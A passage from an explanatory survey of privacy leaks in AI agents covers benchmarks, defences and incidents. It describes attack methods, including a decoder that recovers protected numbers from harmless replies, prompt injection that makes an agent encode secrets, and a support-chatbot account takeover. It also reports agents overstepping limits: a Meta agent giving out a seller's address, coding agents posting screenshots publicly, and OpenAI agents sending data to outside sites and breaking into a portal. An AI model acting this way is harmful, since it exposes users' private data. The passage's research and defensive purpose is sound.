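The leaks were concentrated in text that agents wrote for other people to read. The leak rate was 51.4% for tickets (requests filed for staff to handle) and 34.8% for handoff notes between teams. More than 80% of the message, description and work-notes boxes that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact. Typically, the agent created a detailed record, which was allowed, and then repeated its details in a ticket. In one medical workflow, GPT-5.5 handled the early steps largely correctly but put the patient's symptom, insurance type and card digits into an administrative summary and the handoff note.

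The knee patient's diagnosis also leaked through a free-text box, this one on a booking form. Hu and colleagues point out that restricting a tool's structured fields won't prevent this, because the model can write the same fact into the text box. The over-disclosure rate was 33.1% for medical workflows and 12.3% for travel bookings. For facts about mental health, it was 27.7%.

### Drawing a conclusion nobody asked for

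Marking facts one by one doesn't help when no single fact is sensitive. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the lunch guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. The assistant combines these facts and mentions a possible job search in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

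The researchers define the risk by three conditions. The conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and two or more results together do. The current version of their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 cases, which they built backwards:

1. They chose a sensitive conclusion, such as a health condition or a legal problem.
2. They split it into two to five clues, each too weak to reveal it alone.
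3. They placed each clue in the results of a different tool, next to information that the task would require.
4. They added irrelevant tools to make six in total.
5. They wrote an ordinary request that needed the right tools but not the conclusion.

A model first chooses tools from their descriptions, then reads the tools' stored results and writes an answer. An answer counts as a leak if it states or clearly implies the conclusion.

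Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. The best, GPT-5.4, leaked it in 86.4%. Leakage rose from 78.7% with two clues to 93.4% with five.

These rates measure how often a model reveals a hidden conclusion after reading the clues to it. They don't mean that agents do so in nine out of ten ordinary tasks, because every test case contains a hidden conclusion and requires the model to read and use each result that holds a clue. Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the figure as an estimate for deployed agents. Models can leave the conclusion out, as GPT-5.4 did in one case. It and Qwen3-32B read the same results and correctly reported that two sets of records matched, but only Qwen3-32B went on to explain that a code in the records referred to custody and a court outcome.

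Four of the models could reason in writing before answering. When they did, leakage in their answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the reasoning contained the conclusion in 82.4% of runs. In 11.0% of runs, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning, which would still matter if a product displayed or stored that text.

This is compositional leakage, which access control and information-flow control both struggle to prevent.

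### Messages between agents

Dividing a task among agents adds another place for private data to go. El Yagoubi and colleagues studied this using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task required three of them. Five models each ran the scenarios twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator passed work to a second agent, giving 4,979 valid paired runs.

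| Model | Leak in the pair's final answer | Leak in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% |

Single agents leaked data in 43.2% of their final answers, so splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the coordinator got more structured instructions. In 41.7% of runs, the pair's answer didn't leak but an internal message or the shared memory contained data the task didn't need, which someone checking only the answers would have missed.

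Half of the scenarios included an attack, but attacks had little effect on how often messages leaked data. The leak rate was 69.3% in scenarios without an attack and 66.3% in those with the strongest attacks. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked data through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but attacks can't explain it, because the rate in the larger test was 69.3% even without them. The rate seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the agents. All five models are several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

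El Yagoubi and colleagues' strict rule can count an internal message as a leak even if nobody unauthorised reads it. They claim to measure breaches of data minimisation and the conditions that make disclosure more likely, not actual disclosures to outsiders. For the clinic, the seriousness of such a leak depends on who runs the insurance agent. If the insurer runs it, the patient's full record has left the clinic. If the clinic runs both agents on its own servers and deletes the messages, the 68.8% is better understood as measuring exposure than harm.

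### What instructions and further training can do

The simplest safeguard is an instruction to respect privacy. The next table compares such instructions with filters and training. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the next four from Qiao and colleagues, and the rest from El Yagoubi and colleagues. Where researchers tried several instructions, the table gives the one with the lowest leakage.

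| What the researchers measured | Safeguard | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded data collected, GPT-5.1 | Instruction | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Unneeded data collected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Instruction | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Sensitive conclusion in the answer, reasoning off | Instruction | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| Sensitive conclusion in the answer, reasoning on | Instruction | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Sensitive conclusion in the answer, Qwen3-32B on new cases | Instruction | 78.4% | 74.0% |
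| Sensitive conclusion in the answer, Qwen3-32B on new cases | Further training | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| Final answers | Instruction | 48% | 19% |
| Internal messages and memory | Instruction | 31% | 29% |
| Final answers | Output filter | 48% | 1% |
| Internal messages and memory | Output filter | 31% | 31% |
| Internal messages and memory | Filter on those channels | 31.5% | 2.4% |

Instructions reduced leakage in every test, but most of it remained except in final answers. Zhang and colleagues told the agent never to expose personal data and listed the protected categories, but they don't describe any rule about requesting fewer fields. An instruction about what to collect might reduce over-collection further.

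A stricter instruction can also lower task completion. In the tests with reasoning, telling agents to disclose only what the task needed cut leakage to 69.8%, but completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. When agents were told to follow privacy law and policy, completion was 99.0%, but leakage was higher, at 73.3%.

Qiao and colleagues' training method, TOP-Align, has two stages. The model first learns from answers that complete the task without the sensitive conclusion. It then learns from pairs of answers, one safe and one flawed, to prefer the safe one. The first stage cut leakage from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the second cut it to 64.8%. Completion barely changed, from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model wasn't simply refusing. However, the researchers trained only one model. They also built the 500 test cases by the same procedure as the training cases, so a model trained this way might do less well on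 tasks that look different.

Filters work well on the channels they cover. A filter on the final answer removed nearly all leaks there but none from the messages. When El Yagoubi and colleagues also filtered the messages and memory, leakage in those channels fell to 2.4%, while task completion dropped from 78.6% to 73.9%. The benchmark supplied this filter with a list of the fields each task required. In practice, the clinic would have to write that list itself, much like the labels for information-flow control.

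Hu and colleagues tested no safeguards. Evertz and colleagues tried five defences against deliberate attacks, including tags around untrusted text and classifiers that look for malicious requests. These cut the attacks' success by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but Llama 3.1 70B still leaked the secret in about 24% of attempts.

### A number recovered from harmless answers

All of these studies count a leak only if the private fact appears in the text in some form. They would miss the attack in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, which works out a secret number from harmless replies. The eight models in that study, all since superseded, refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The attack has four steps:

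1. The attacker gets ordinary access to the same model, writes a confidentiality instruction and inserts invented numbers for the model to protect.
2. The attacker sends harmless requests and collects the replies. Since the attacker chose the numbers, each reply comes with a known answer.
3. The attacker trains a small language model, called a decoder, to predict the protected digits from the replies.
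4. The attacker sends harmless requests to the victim's assistant and runs the decoder on what comes back.

On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack recovered 82% of four-digit numbers when it chose each request based on the digits already recovered, and 44% when the requests were fixed. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed requests also recovered 44%, but adapting them lowered the rate to 23%. The attack recovered two-digit numbers every time on both models. Only GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted it on longer numbers.

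These figures are the best case for an attacker. The researchers tried many combinations of request and decoder and report the most successful one for each model, tested on about 100 numbers.

The proposed cause is suppression, where the model systematically avoids the value it has to protect. For example, a model that must not reveal a 7 might write slightly fewer 7s in unrelated text, and over many replies the shortage would reveal the 7. Across the eight models, stronger suppression went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95). That alone wouldn't establish the cause, but the researchers also varied the confidentiality instruction on Claude Opus 4.6. With a terse one-line instruction, the decoder got 5.4% of digits right, below the 10% expected from guessing. With a long and detailed policy, it got 64.3% right. An operator who tries to prevent leaks by writing a more emphatic instruction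 could therefore make this kind of leak worse.

For the attack to work, the attacker must know how many digits the number has, because the decoder produces a fixed number of them. The operator must also have told the model which value to protect, since a general instruction to be discreet gives it no particular value to avoid. The attacker doesn't need token probabilities or the exact wording of the operator's instruction.

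A diagnosis is harder to recover than a number. In a second test, the researchers tried to infer 15 facts about invented users, such as health conditions and financial events, from Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary replies. They compared a classifier trained on the model's replies with a judge that only read the text. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14.0% of the true facts and the judge detected 8.2%. At a looser threshold, the classifier detected 64% of the true facts but also wrongly flagged about 32% of the false ones. Someone trying to learn whether the knee patient has depression would get weak evidence at best.

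The researchers also tested an active version, in which prompt injection makes an agent encode a secret in its replies. They used it to recover full Social Security numbers from a test agent.

A judge that reads only text can therefore check whether an answer states a secret, but not whether the answer depends on it. Testing for dependence would require training a decoder for each model, as an attacker would. Systems such as FIDES and CaMeL can avoid the problem by keeping the secret out of the context window of the model that writes the replies.

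### Errors in judging, and disputed norms

Judges also make mistakes with leaks that are visible in the text. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested their detection software on 1,000 labelled passages. It raised a false alarm on 4.8% of the harmless ones and missed 7.4% of the leaks. They describe their leak rates as lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms raise the measured rates. If the same error rates applied to whole runs, the true leak rate would be about 73% instead of 68.8% for internal messages and about 25.5% instead of 27.2% for final answers, so the large gap between them would remain. The 3.3% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers is lower than the false-alarm rate, so that model's answers might not have leaked at all.

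Qiao and colleagues reviewed 30% of their cases by hand and agreed with the judge's verdicts on completion and leakage 90.3% of the time. Their six models ranged from 86.4% to 90.6%, which is too narrow a spread to rank them with confidence. Hu and colleagues give no overall error rate for the software that detects private facts in tool calls.

Even a perfect judge would apply norms that the researchers made up. In the sample hospital workflow, the closing note to staff must not contain the patient's name, although many clinics would want it there. Zhang and colleagues exclude anything that is only useful for confirmation or context, so an agent that checks a second file before reporting a result can score worse than one that doesn't. When two annotators following the same guidelines relabeled a sample of Hu and colleagues' data, they gave the same answer for 93.1% of the fact-tool pairs.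 This agreement shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different one.

The tools are simplified too. TOP-Bench returns stored results instead of running live searches. This may not matter much, because leakage was still 85.5% when two of the models received the results one at a time. The omissions in Hu and colleagues' tests could matter more, because their mock systems don't reproduce a real organisation's access controls or human review, which might stop a bad ticket before anyone else reads it.

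The clinic could address several of these problems by running its own test. It could fill a copy of its booking system with invented patients, have its doctors and receptionists decide which facts each tool needs, and log everything the assistant sends. The leak rate would then reflect the clinic's own norms and tools, and the log would show which form or note needed fixing.

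## Incidents in deployed agents, set against the research record

In simulated tasks, the leaked data belongs to invented people. There are also reports of real leaks from agents, and the evidence behind them varies widely. Some describe accidents in ordinary use, while others describe flaws that researchers found before any known attack. Only a few identify someone who received the data.

### A seller's home address

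In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse made a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the deal.

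Muse leaked the address in a chat message to a stranger. Robb had entered it as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. On 28 September, Meta was still investigating. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. By October, Robb said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*. He had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited.

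According to SiliconANGLE, a component called Sentinel checks Muse's actions, and Muse can't override it. Sentinel allows an action if an existing permission covers it and otherwise asks the user. If Robb is right about the setting, Sentinel may have worked as designed, because he had permitted replies to buyers and his address was part of a reply.

Muse did not have Robb's agreement to give his address to this buyer. Under information-flow control, the address could carry a label with Robb as its only permitted reader, and Muse would have needed his approval to add the buyer. Asking him once per sale seems bearable. A filter that blocked all addresses would be the wrong fix, because a buyer has to know where to collect the keyboard.

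Muse later produced the sentence "I never asked for consent." The sentence may be true, but a model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so Sentinel's log would be better evidence of what happened.

### Screenshots and passwords from coding agents

Coding agents have leaked data on a much larger scale. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Anyone could download them from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In one case, a developer at a manufacturer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository (a project folder) in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records.

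The leaks began when reviewers wanted to see pictures of a change before approving it. GitHub's image upload works only in a web browser, and coding agents work through typed commands, so some agents put the images in a public repository. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this workaround within a week as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse, and then used it to upload over a thousand images and recordings.

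Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers had to see the screenshots and that the private repository could contain only one web page, so it created a public repository for the images. Because the one-page limit narrowed the agent's options, the test shows how the leak can happen but not how likely it is in an ordinary project.

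The missing control was a rule on where the agent could put the screenshots. The simplest such rule stops agents from creating or writing to public repositories. Access control on the billing screen wouldn't have helped, since the agent needed to see the screen to do its work.

The rule also has to cover employees' own GitHub accounts. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's username, so a rule that covered only the company's account would have missed them. Scanners that search for text would also miss a billing record inside a picture. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that security teams should control agents' settings, including whether the agents may work unattended. Glow sells protection for employees' computers, so it has a commercial interest in that advice.

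*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords and access codes for a human-resources system during a routine code review. After failing to find its configuration file, the assistant read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and which often include passwords.

Reading a whole configuration file to get one setting is the same mistake as asking a hospital database for a whole record when the task needs two blood test results. Whatever an agent reads enters its context window, so if an outside company runs the model, the passwords reach that company even if nobody else sees them. The developer could have prevented the exposure through access control, by keeping live passwords out of the environment where the agent ran and giving it only the setting it needed. Warnings are a poor substitute because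 a warning from one session is absent from the next unless something saves it, and the assistant read entire configuration files in ten sessions. As with Muse, part of the evidence is the agent's own admission.

### Training data that left through a tool

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the links were unlisted, meaning anyone with a link could open the image. The images came from people who hadn't opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

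*OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its research agents wrongly passed training and evaluation data to outside services. Less than half of the data came from users. OpenAI is investigating the case along with others in which agents acted outside their intended tasks.

Although the images were training data, this was a system-level leak. The agents had access to the files and sent them out, without any model reproducing the images from its weights. Training with differential privacy would have made no difference, because it doesn't protect the original files. OpenAI could have prevented the leak by blocking the research environment from sending data to unapproved outside sites.

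As a second safeguard, OpenAI removes metadata, names and contact details before training, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. This protects typed messages better than photographs, in which a face or a letter on a desk may identify someone. OpenAI declined to say whether the 53 images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, so outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was. Hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure.

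### Flaws that researchers found, and one that attackers used

Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool, searches the web and can read a user's Gmail account if the user connects it. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw that could have let attackers take data from connected accounts. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed it on 3 September and that the researchers had no evidence of any attack. The tool had access to both private mail and the open web. A rule that kept the contents of the mail out of web requests would have prevented leaks through those requests, whatever trick an attacker used.

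Mireshghallah and Li describe a similar weakness in agents connected to Supabase, a database service. A malicious user tricked an agent that was handling support tickets into reading private data and writing it into the ticket, where the user could see it. The agent had full access to the database. If it had been able to read only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, the trick would have revealed nothing new. Mireshghallah and Li call this an incident but don't name a victim.

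In June 2026, Willison (2026) described hackers who took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. He had doubted the story until he saw several sources verify it. The attackers needed no hidden instructions because the bot could complete the whole account-recovery process. Control of an account normally includes access to its private messages. Basic access control failed, since the system should have checked that the person asking owned the account, for example by sending a code to the email address already on file.

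### What case reports can't measure

A documented case proves that a leak can happen in a real product, but not how often, because nobody has counted the occasions when one could have happened. People had downloaded Muse 3 million times, according to the Guardian's figures in Bot Mutiny, but we can't calculate a leak rate from one bad sale and that total. Many of those people never sold anything, and Muse may have given out other addresses without causing a complaint. Robb found out about the leak because a stranger had stood outside his home. For PixelLeak too, the number of images is known, but not the number of times that agents handled screenshots correctly.

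The public also hears about only some incidents. Robb reviews technology for a living, and people shared his posts widely. Glow could find the screenshots because they were on a public site. A leak that appears only in a company's own logs may never become public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The acknowledgment came a day after researchers published their own account, which described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

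Companies may be slow to disclose an incident even when they intend to. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents only after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted them to look. OpenAI has since promised to report incidents even when their significance is uncertain. The number of known cases could therefore rise even if agents' behaviour doesn't change.

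None of these cases is a leak from a model's weights, but that is weak evidence that such leaks are rare. An agent that sends data to the wrong place usually leaves a message, a file or a log entry. If the clinic's model recited a line from the knee patient's old note to a stranger, the stranger might think the model had made it up. The patient would never hear of it, and the log would show an ordinary answer. Anyone who suspected a leak would need the training data to confirm it, as the researchers who attacked GPT-2 did.

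Suppose people notice and report one in 100 leaks from agents but only one in 10,000 leaks from model weights. Twenty reports about agents would then represent about 2,000 leaks, while a single report about weights would represent about 10,000. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't tell from the reports which kind of leak is more common.

### A count of 1,322 papers

Most research on AI privacy has focused on training data and stored conversations rather than agents. Mireshghallah and Li measured this in 2025 by sorting 1,322 papers according to which of five types of incident each could help identify or prevent.

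| Type of incident | Example | Share of papers | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model repeats personal details from its training data | 48.4% | 640 |
| Direct chat leakage | An intruder, a court or the public obtains stored conversations | 43.6% | 576 |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An agent passes on mail or documents that it has read | 2.0% | 26 |
| Indirect attribute inference | A model works out where someone is from a photo | 5.8% | 77 |
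| Direct attribute aggregation | A search agent finds a pet's name that someone uses as a security answer | 0.2% | 3 |

The papers came from eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025. GPT-4.1, since replaced by newer models, selected the papers about privacy in modern AI and then assigned each one a type. The researchers compared its selections with their own labels on 150 papers and found two errors. They also checked the types it assigned to 50 papers and again found two errors.

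Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to almost 14%. The main finding is that training data leakage and direct chat leakage account for 92% of papers. Even if the error rate were at the high end and every error had inflated that figure, the true share would still be close to 80%. The 2.0% for agents is much less certain, because an error rate of 4% across all the papers would mean about 53 wrong labels, twice the number of papers in that category.

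The two large categories are also broader than their names suggest. Training data leakage includes work on stealing whole models, which need not expose anyone's personal data. Direct chat leakage includes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the raw data in one place. Researchers were developing both long before people confided in chatbots. The 92% therefore reflects work on established methods more than interest in memorised text or chat logs.

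Some of the recent cases don't fit neatly into one type. Muse's message belongs under indirect leakage, but Mireshghallah and Li's table of types lists only a malicious third party as the viewer for that type, and Robb's buyer was an honest customer. Their text does recognise that agents leak data without an attacker. OpenAI's 53 images combine two types, since they were training data that agents passed on.

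### Is the attention misplaced?

Mireshghallah and Li call the focus on training data a "significant misallocation of research effort" and attribute it to the well-developed research communities around differential privacy, encryption and federated learning. They argue that models trained on enormous, varied datasets with few repetitions memorise little that matters. Agents, by contrast, have private data and broad permissions, and their designers rely on users to catch mistakes. Mireshghallah and Li cite studies that found people largely ineffective at this.

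Experiments on pre-trained models partly support them, since the attacks rarely succeeded on text that appeared only once in the training data. But they go further, claiming that text which appears fewer than four times poses no significant privacy risk. They cite the study that extracted text from GPT-2 for this, but that study recovered six people's usernames from a chat that appeared in a single training document. Such cases seem to be rare.

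They concede that fine-tuning is riskier, and they cite work in which it raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. Their main argument therefore doesn't cover a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' notes.

The paper count alone can't show that research effort is misplaced, because it doesn't measure how much harm each type of incident causes or how much of that harm another paper could prevent. Mireshghallah and Li list real breaches but don't total the victims by type. The largest breaches they list exposed chat archives, which belong to a category with 43.6% of the papers. They argue more convincingly that papers in this category mostly study ways to avoid collecting data centrally, while the breaches happened at companies that had already collected it.

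The ten-year window also exaggerates how little agents have been studied. The published shares combine all ten years, and agents built on language models were barely in use for most of that time. A count for 2026 alone would include PrivacyPeek, ToolPrivacyBench and AgentLeak, and would probably show a considerably larger share of work on agents.

Training data stored in a model's weights is also a concern, even if it seldom leaks today. Meta can change what a standing permission allows, and OpenAI could fix the flaw in Deep Research in its own service, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If someone discovers a better extraction method in five years, it will work on every old copy. Data that an agent has already sent can be just as hard to retrieve, but the operator can at least prevent further leaks.

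Research on training data has also produced proofs, which hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Garby and colleagues have since proved a guarantee for agents under information-flow control, so proofs are no longer a reason to favour research on training data over research on agents. Both kinds of protection still lower performance considerably.

Researchers have extended membership inference and differential privacy from models to document stores. Some of the 640 papers on training data therefore contributed to protecting agents, although the count does not reflect this.

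The case for more research on agents is still strong, because real leaks through agents are now well documented and the research category that covers them had about 26 papers in ten years. If the clinic uses a ready-made model and keeps patients' data only in its record store, the most likely leak is the one in the booking form, so the clinic should focus on preventing it. If the clinic fine-tunes the model on old notes, it also faces the one kind of training-data leak that Mireshghallah and Li accept as a serious risk.

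## Logs and stored conversations

When the booking assistant fills in the surgeon's form, it sends the knee patient's diagnosis to one outside practice. The systems that recorded the booking also keep copies of it, which people not involved in the appointment may read months later.

### What the logs of one booking contain

Developers log each step an agent takes because they couldn't otherwise work out why it failed. A full set of logs for the clinic might look like this.

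| Record | What it could hold after the booking | Who may keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The receptionist's request and everything else in the context window | The clinic, the model's provider, any company that forwards requests |
| Retrieved text | The patient's whole record | The clinic, the supplier of its search software |
| Tool arguments and results | The text of the booking form and the reply | The clinic, the surgeon's practice, the form's supplier |
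| Reasoning | A remark that her medication might affect the anaesthetic | The model's provider, sometimes the clinic |
| Error trace | The form text again, copied when a submission failed | The clinic's IT staff, an outside monitoring service |

The receptionist sees almost none of this in the answer, so the clinic can learn very little from checking answers about what its logs contain.

The logs also store the same data many times, because the software resends the whole context window to the model at every step. Suppose the booking takes ten calls to the model and the patient's record arrives after the second. Calls three to ten all include the record, so a log that stores every request in full holds eight copies of it. If the clinic, a forwarding company and the model's provider each keep such a log, there are 24 copies.

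Running the model on the clinic's own computers would remove the provider's copies but not the copies that tools receive. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of a local agent that checks the weather at its user's doctor's office by sending the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. In the paper's preliminary tests of a smart-home agent, the request alone revealed personal or sensitive details in most tool calls.

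### Storage that anyone could open

302.ai connects its customers to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could read. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with the prompts, replies, times and costs. Some contained dates of birth and home addresses. More than 26,000 archive files held more conversations and the documents users had attached to them. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything.

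Some of the logs came from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot. Its customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. Patients would be in the same position if their clinic rented a model through an intermediary.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed conversations through a share button that worked as designed. Pressing it created a web page containing the conversation, and search engines could list that page. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations, a figure Mireshghallah and Li also give. The users had agreed to share these chats, but many presumably meant to share them with just one friend. xAI could have respected that choice by letting only a named recipient open the page.

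The largest of these exposures involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives users access to several companies' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher called Harry accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app stored its data with Google Firebase, and its settings let practically anyone register as an authenticated user and open the database. Harry found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iOS apps, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Codeway, which makes Chat & Ask AI, reportedly fixed the flaw within hours of his report in January 2026, but nobody knows whether anyone else had copied the messages by then.

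Deleting logs quickly offers limited protection when anyone can access the storage. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* describes a server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt. The server held only a few days of logs at a time, but new ones kept arriving, so someone who copied them every few days for a year could have collected a year of logs. The logs also contained access tokens, which an intruder could have used to take over accounts and read their stored chats.

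### Prompts stolen from the companies that run the models

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested for leaks that occur after a prompt is sent. Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained web links and login credentials that appeared nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have got it from that prompt.

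Attackers broke into at least three providers. In the largest breach, they took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). These included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were evidently copying traffic as it arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

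At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which means the provider should not routinely store the prompt after processing it. The flag limits what an honest provider keeps, but an intruder inside the provider's systems can ignore it.

Providers can also break zero-retention rules themselves. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted that its security software had extracted web links from customers' requests, including some requests flagged for zero retention, stored the links in security logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax says it found no other disclosure of the prompts, but a private link to a patient's scan may be the most sensitive part of a clinic's prompt.

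In another case, someone posted a test link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt that contained it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

After the report, OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to many providers, removed three of those providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

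Dragos's method detects only readers who use what they find. Someone who only copied prompts would have gone unnoticed, so three breaches is a minimum, and the test gives no estimate of how many real prompts leaked.

Deleting the ordinary logs on time doesn't remove copies of prompts stored elsewhere, and those copies are easy to forget. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had saved samples of prompts in a private repository for software testing. One of its coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository.

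People whose data leaks often have no direct dealings with the company that lost it. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking service.

### How long the large companies keep chats

Mireshghallah and Li collected the rules for consumer accounts as of autumn 2025. Companies revise these rules often. For example, Anthropic had at the time just extended its normal retention period from 30 days to five years for users who don't opt out of training.

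| Type of chat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normally erased within 30 days of deletion | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training | 18 months by default |
| Rated by the user | OpenAI may train on the whole chat, even after an opt-out | Up to 10 years | Up to 3 years |
| Flagged for safety or reviewed by staff | At least 30 days, possibly indefinitely | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat |

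At Anthropic, a user who had opted out of training could extend a chat's retention from 30 days to ten years by clicking the thumbs-up button. Few people would expect rating an answer to have that effect. ChatGPT's "temporary" chats also stayed on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days.

Business contracts are stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic excluded enterprise customers' data from training by default and offered agreements to retain nothing. The clinic could sign such an agreement, but it would cover only the clinic's account. If a receptionist pasted the knee patient's note into a personal chatbot account for a summary, the consumer rules would apply.

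### Chats as evidence in someone else's lawsuit

A court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and business customers using OpenAI's API. Mireshghallah and Li note that it exempted customers with zero-retention agreements.

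OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the preservation order. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would still leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. The district judge upheld the magistrate judge's order in January 2026.

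A protective order limits who may read the sample. Removing names offers some protection, but less for conversations than for tables of figures, because people describe their own lives in conversations. Someone who mentions her employer, a knee operation and an antidepressant may be recognisable without her name. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit and had no reason to expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. A zero-retention agreement protected business customers here because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

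### From the log into the weights

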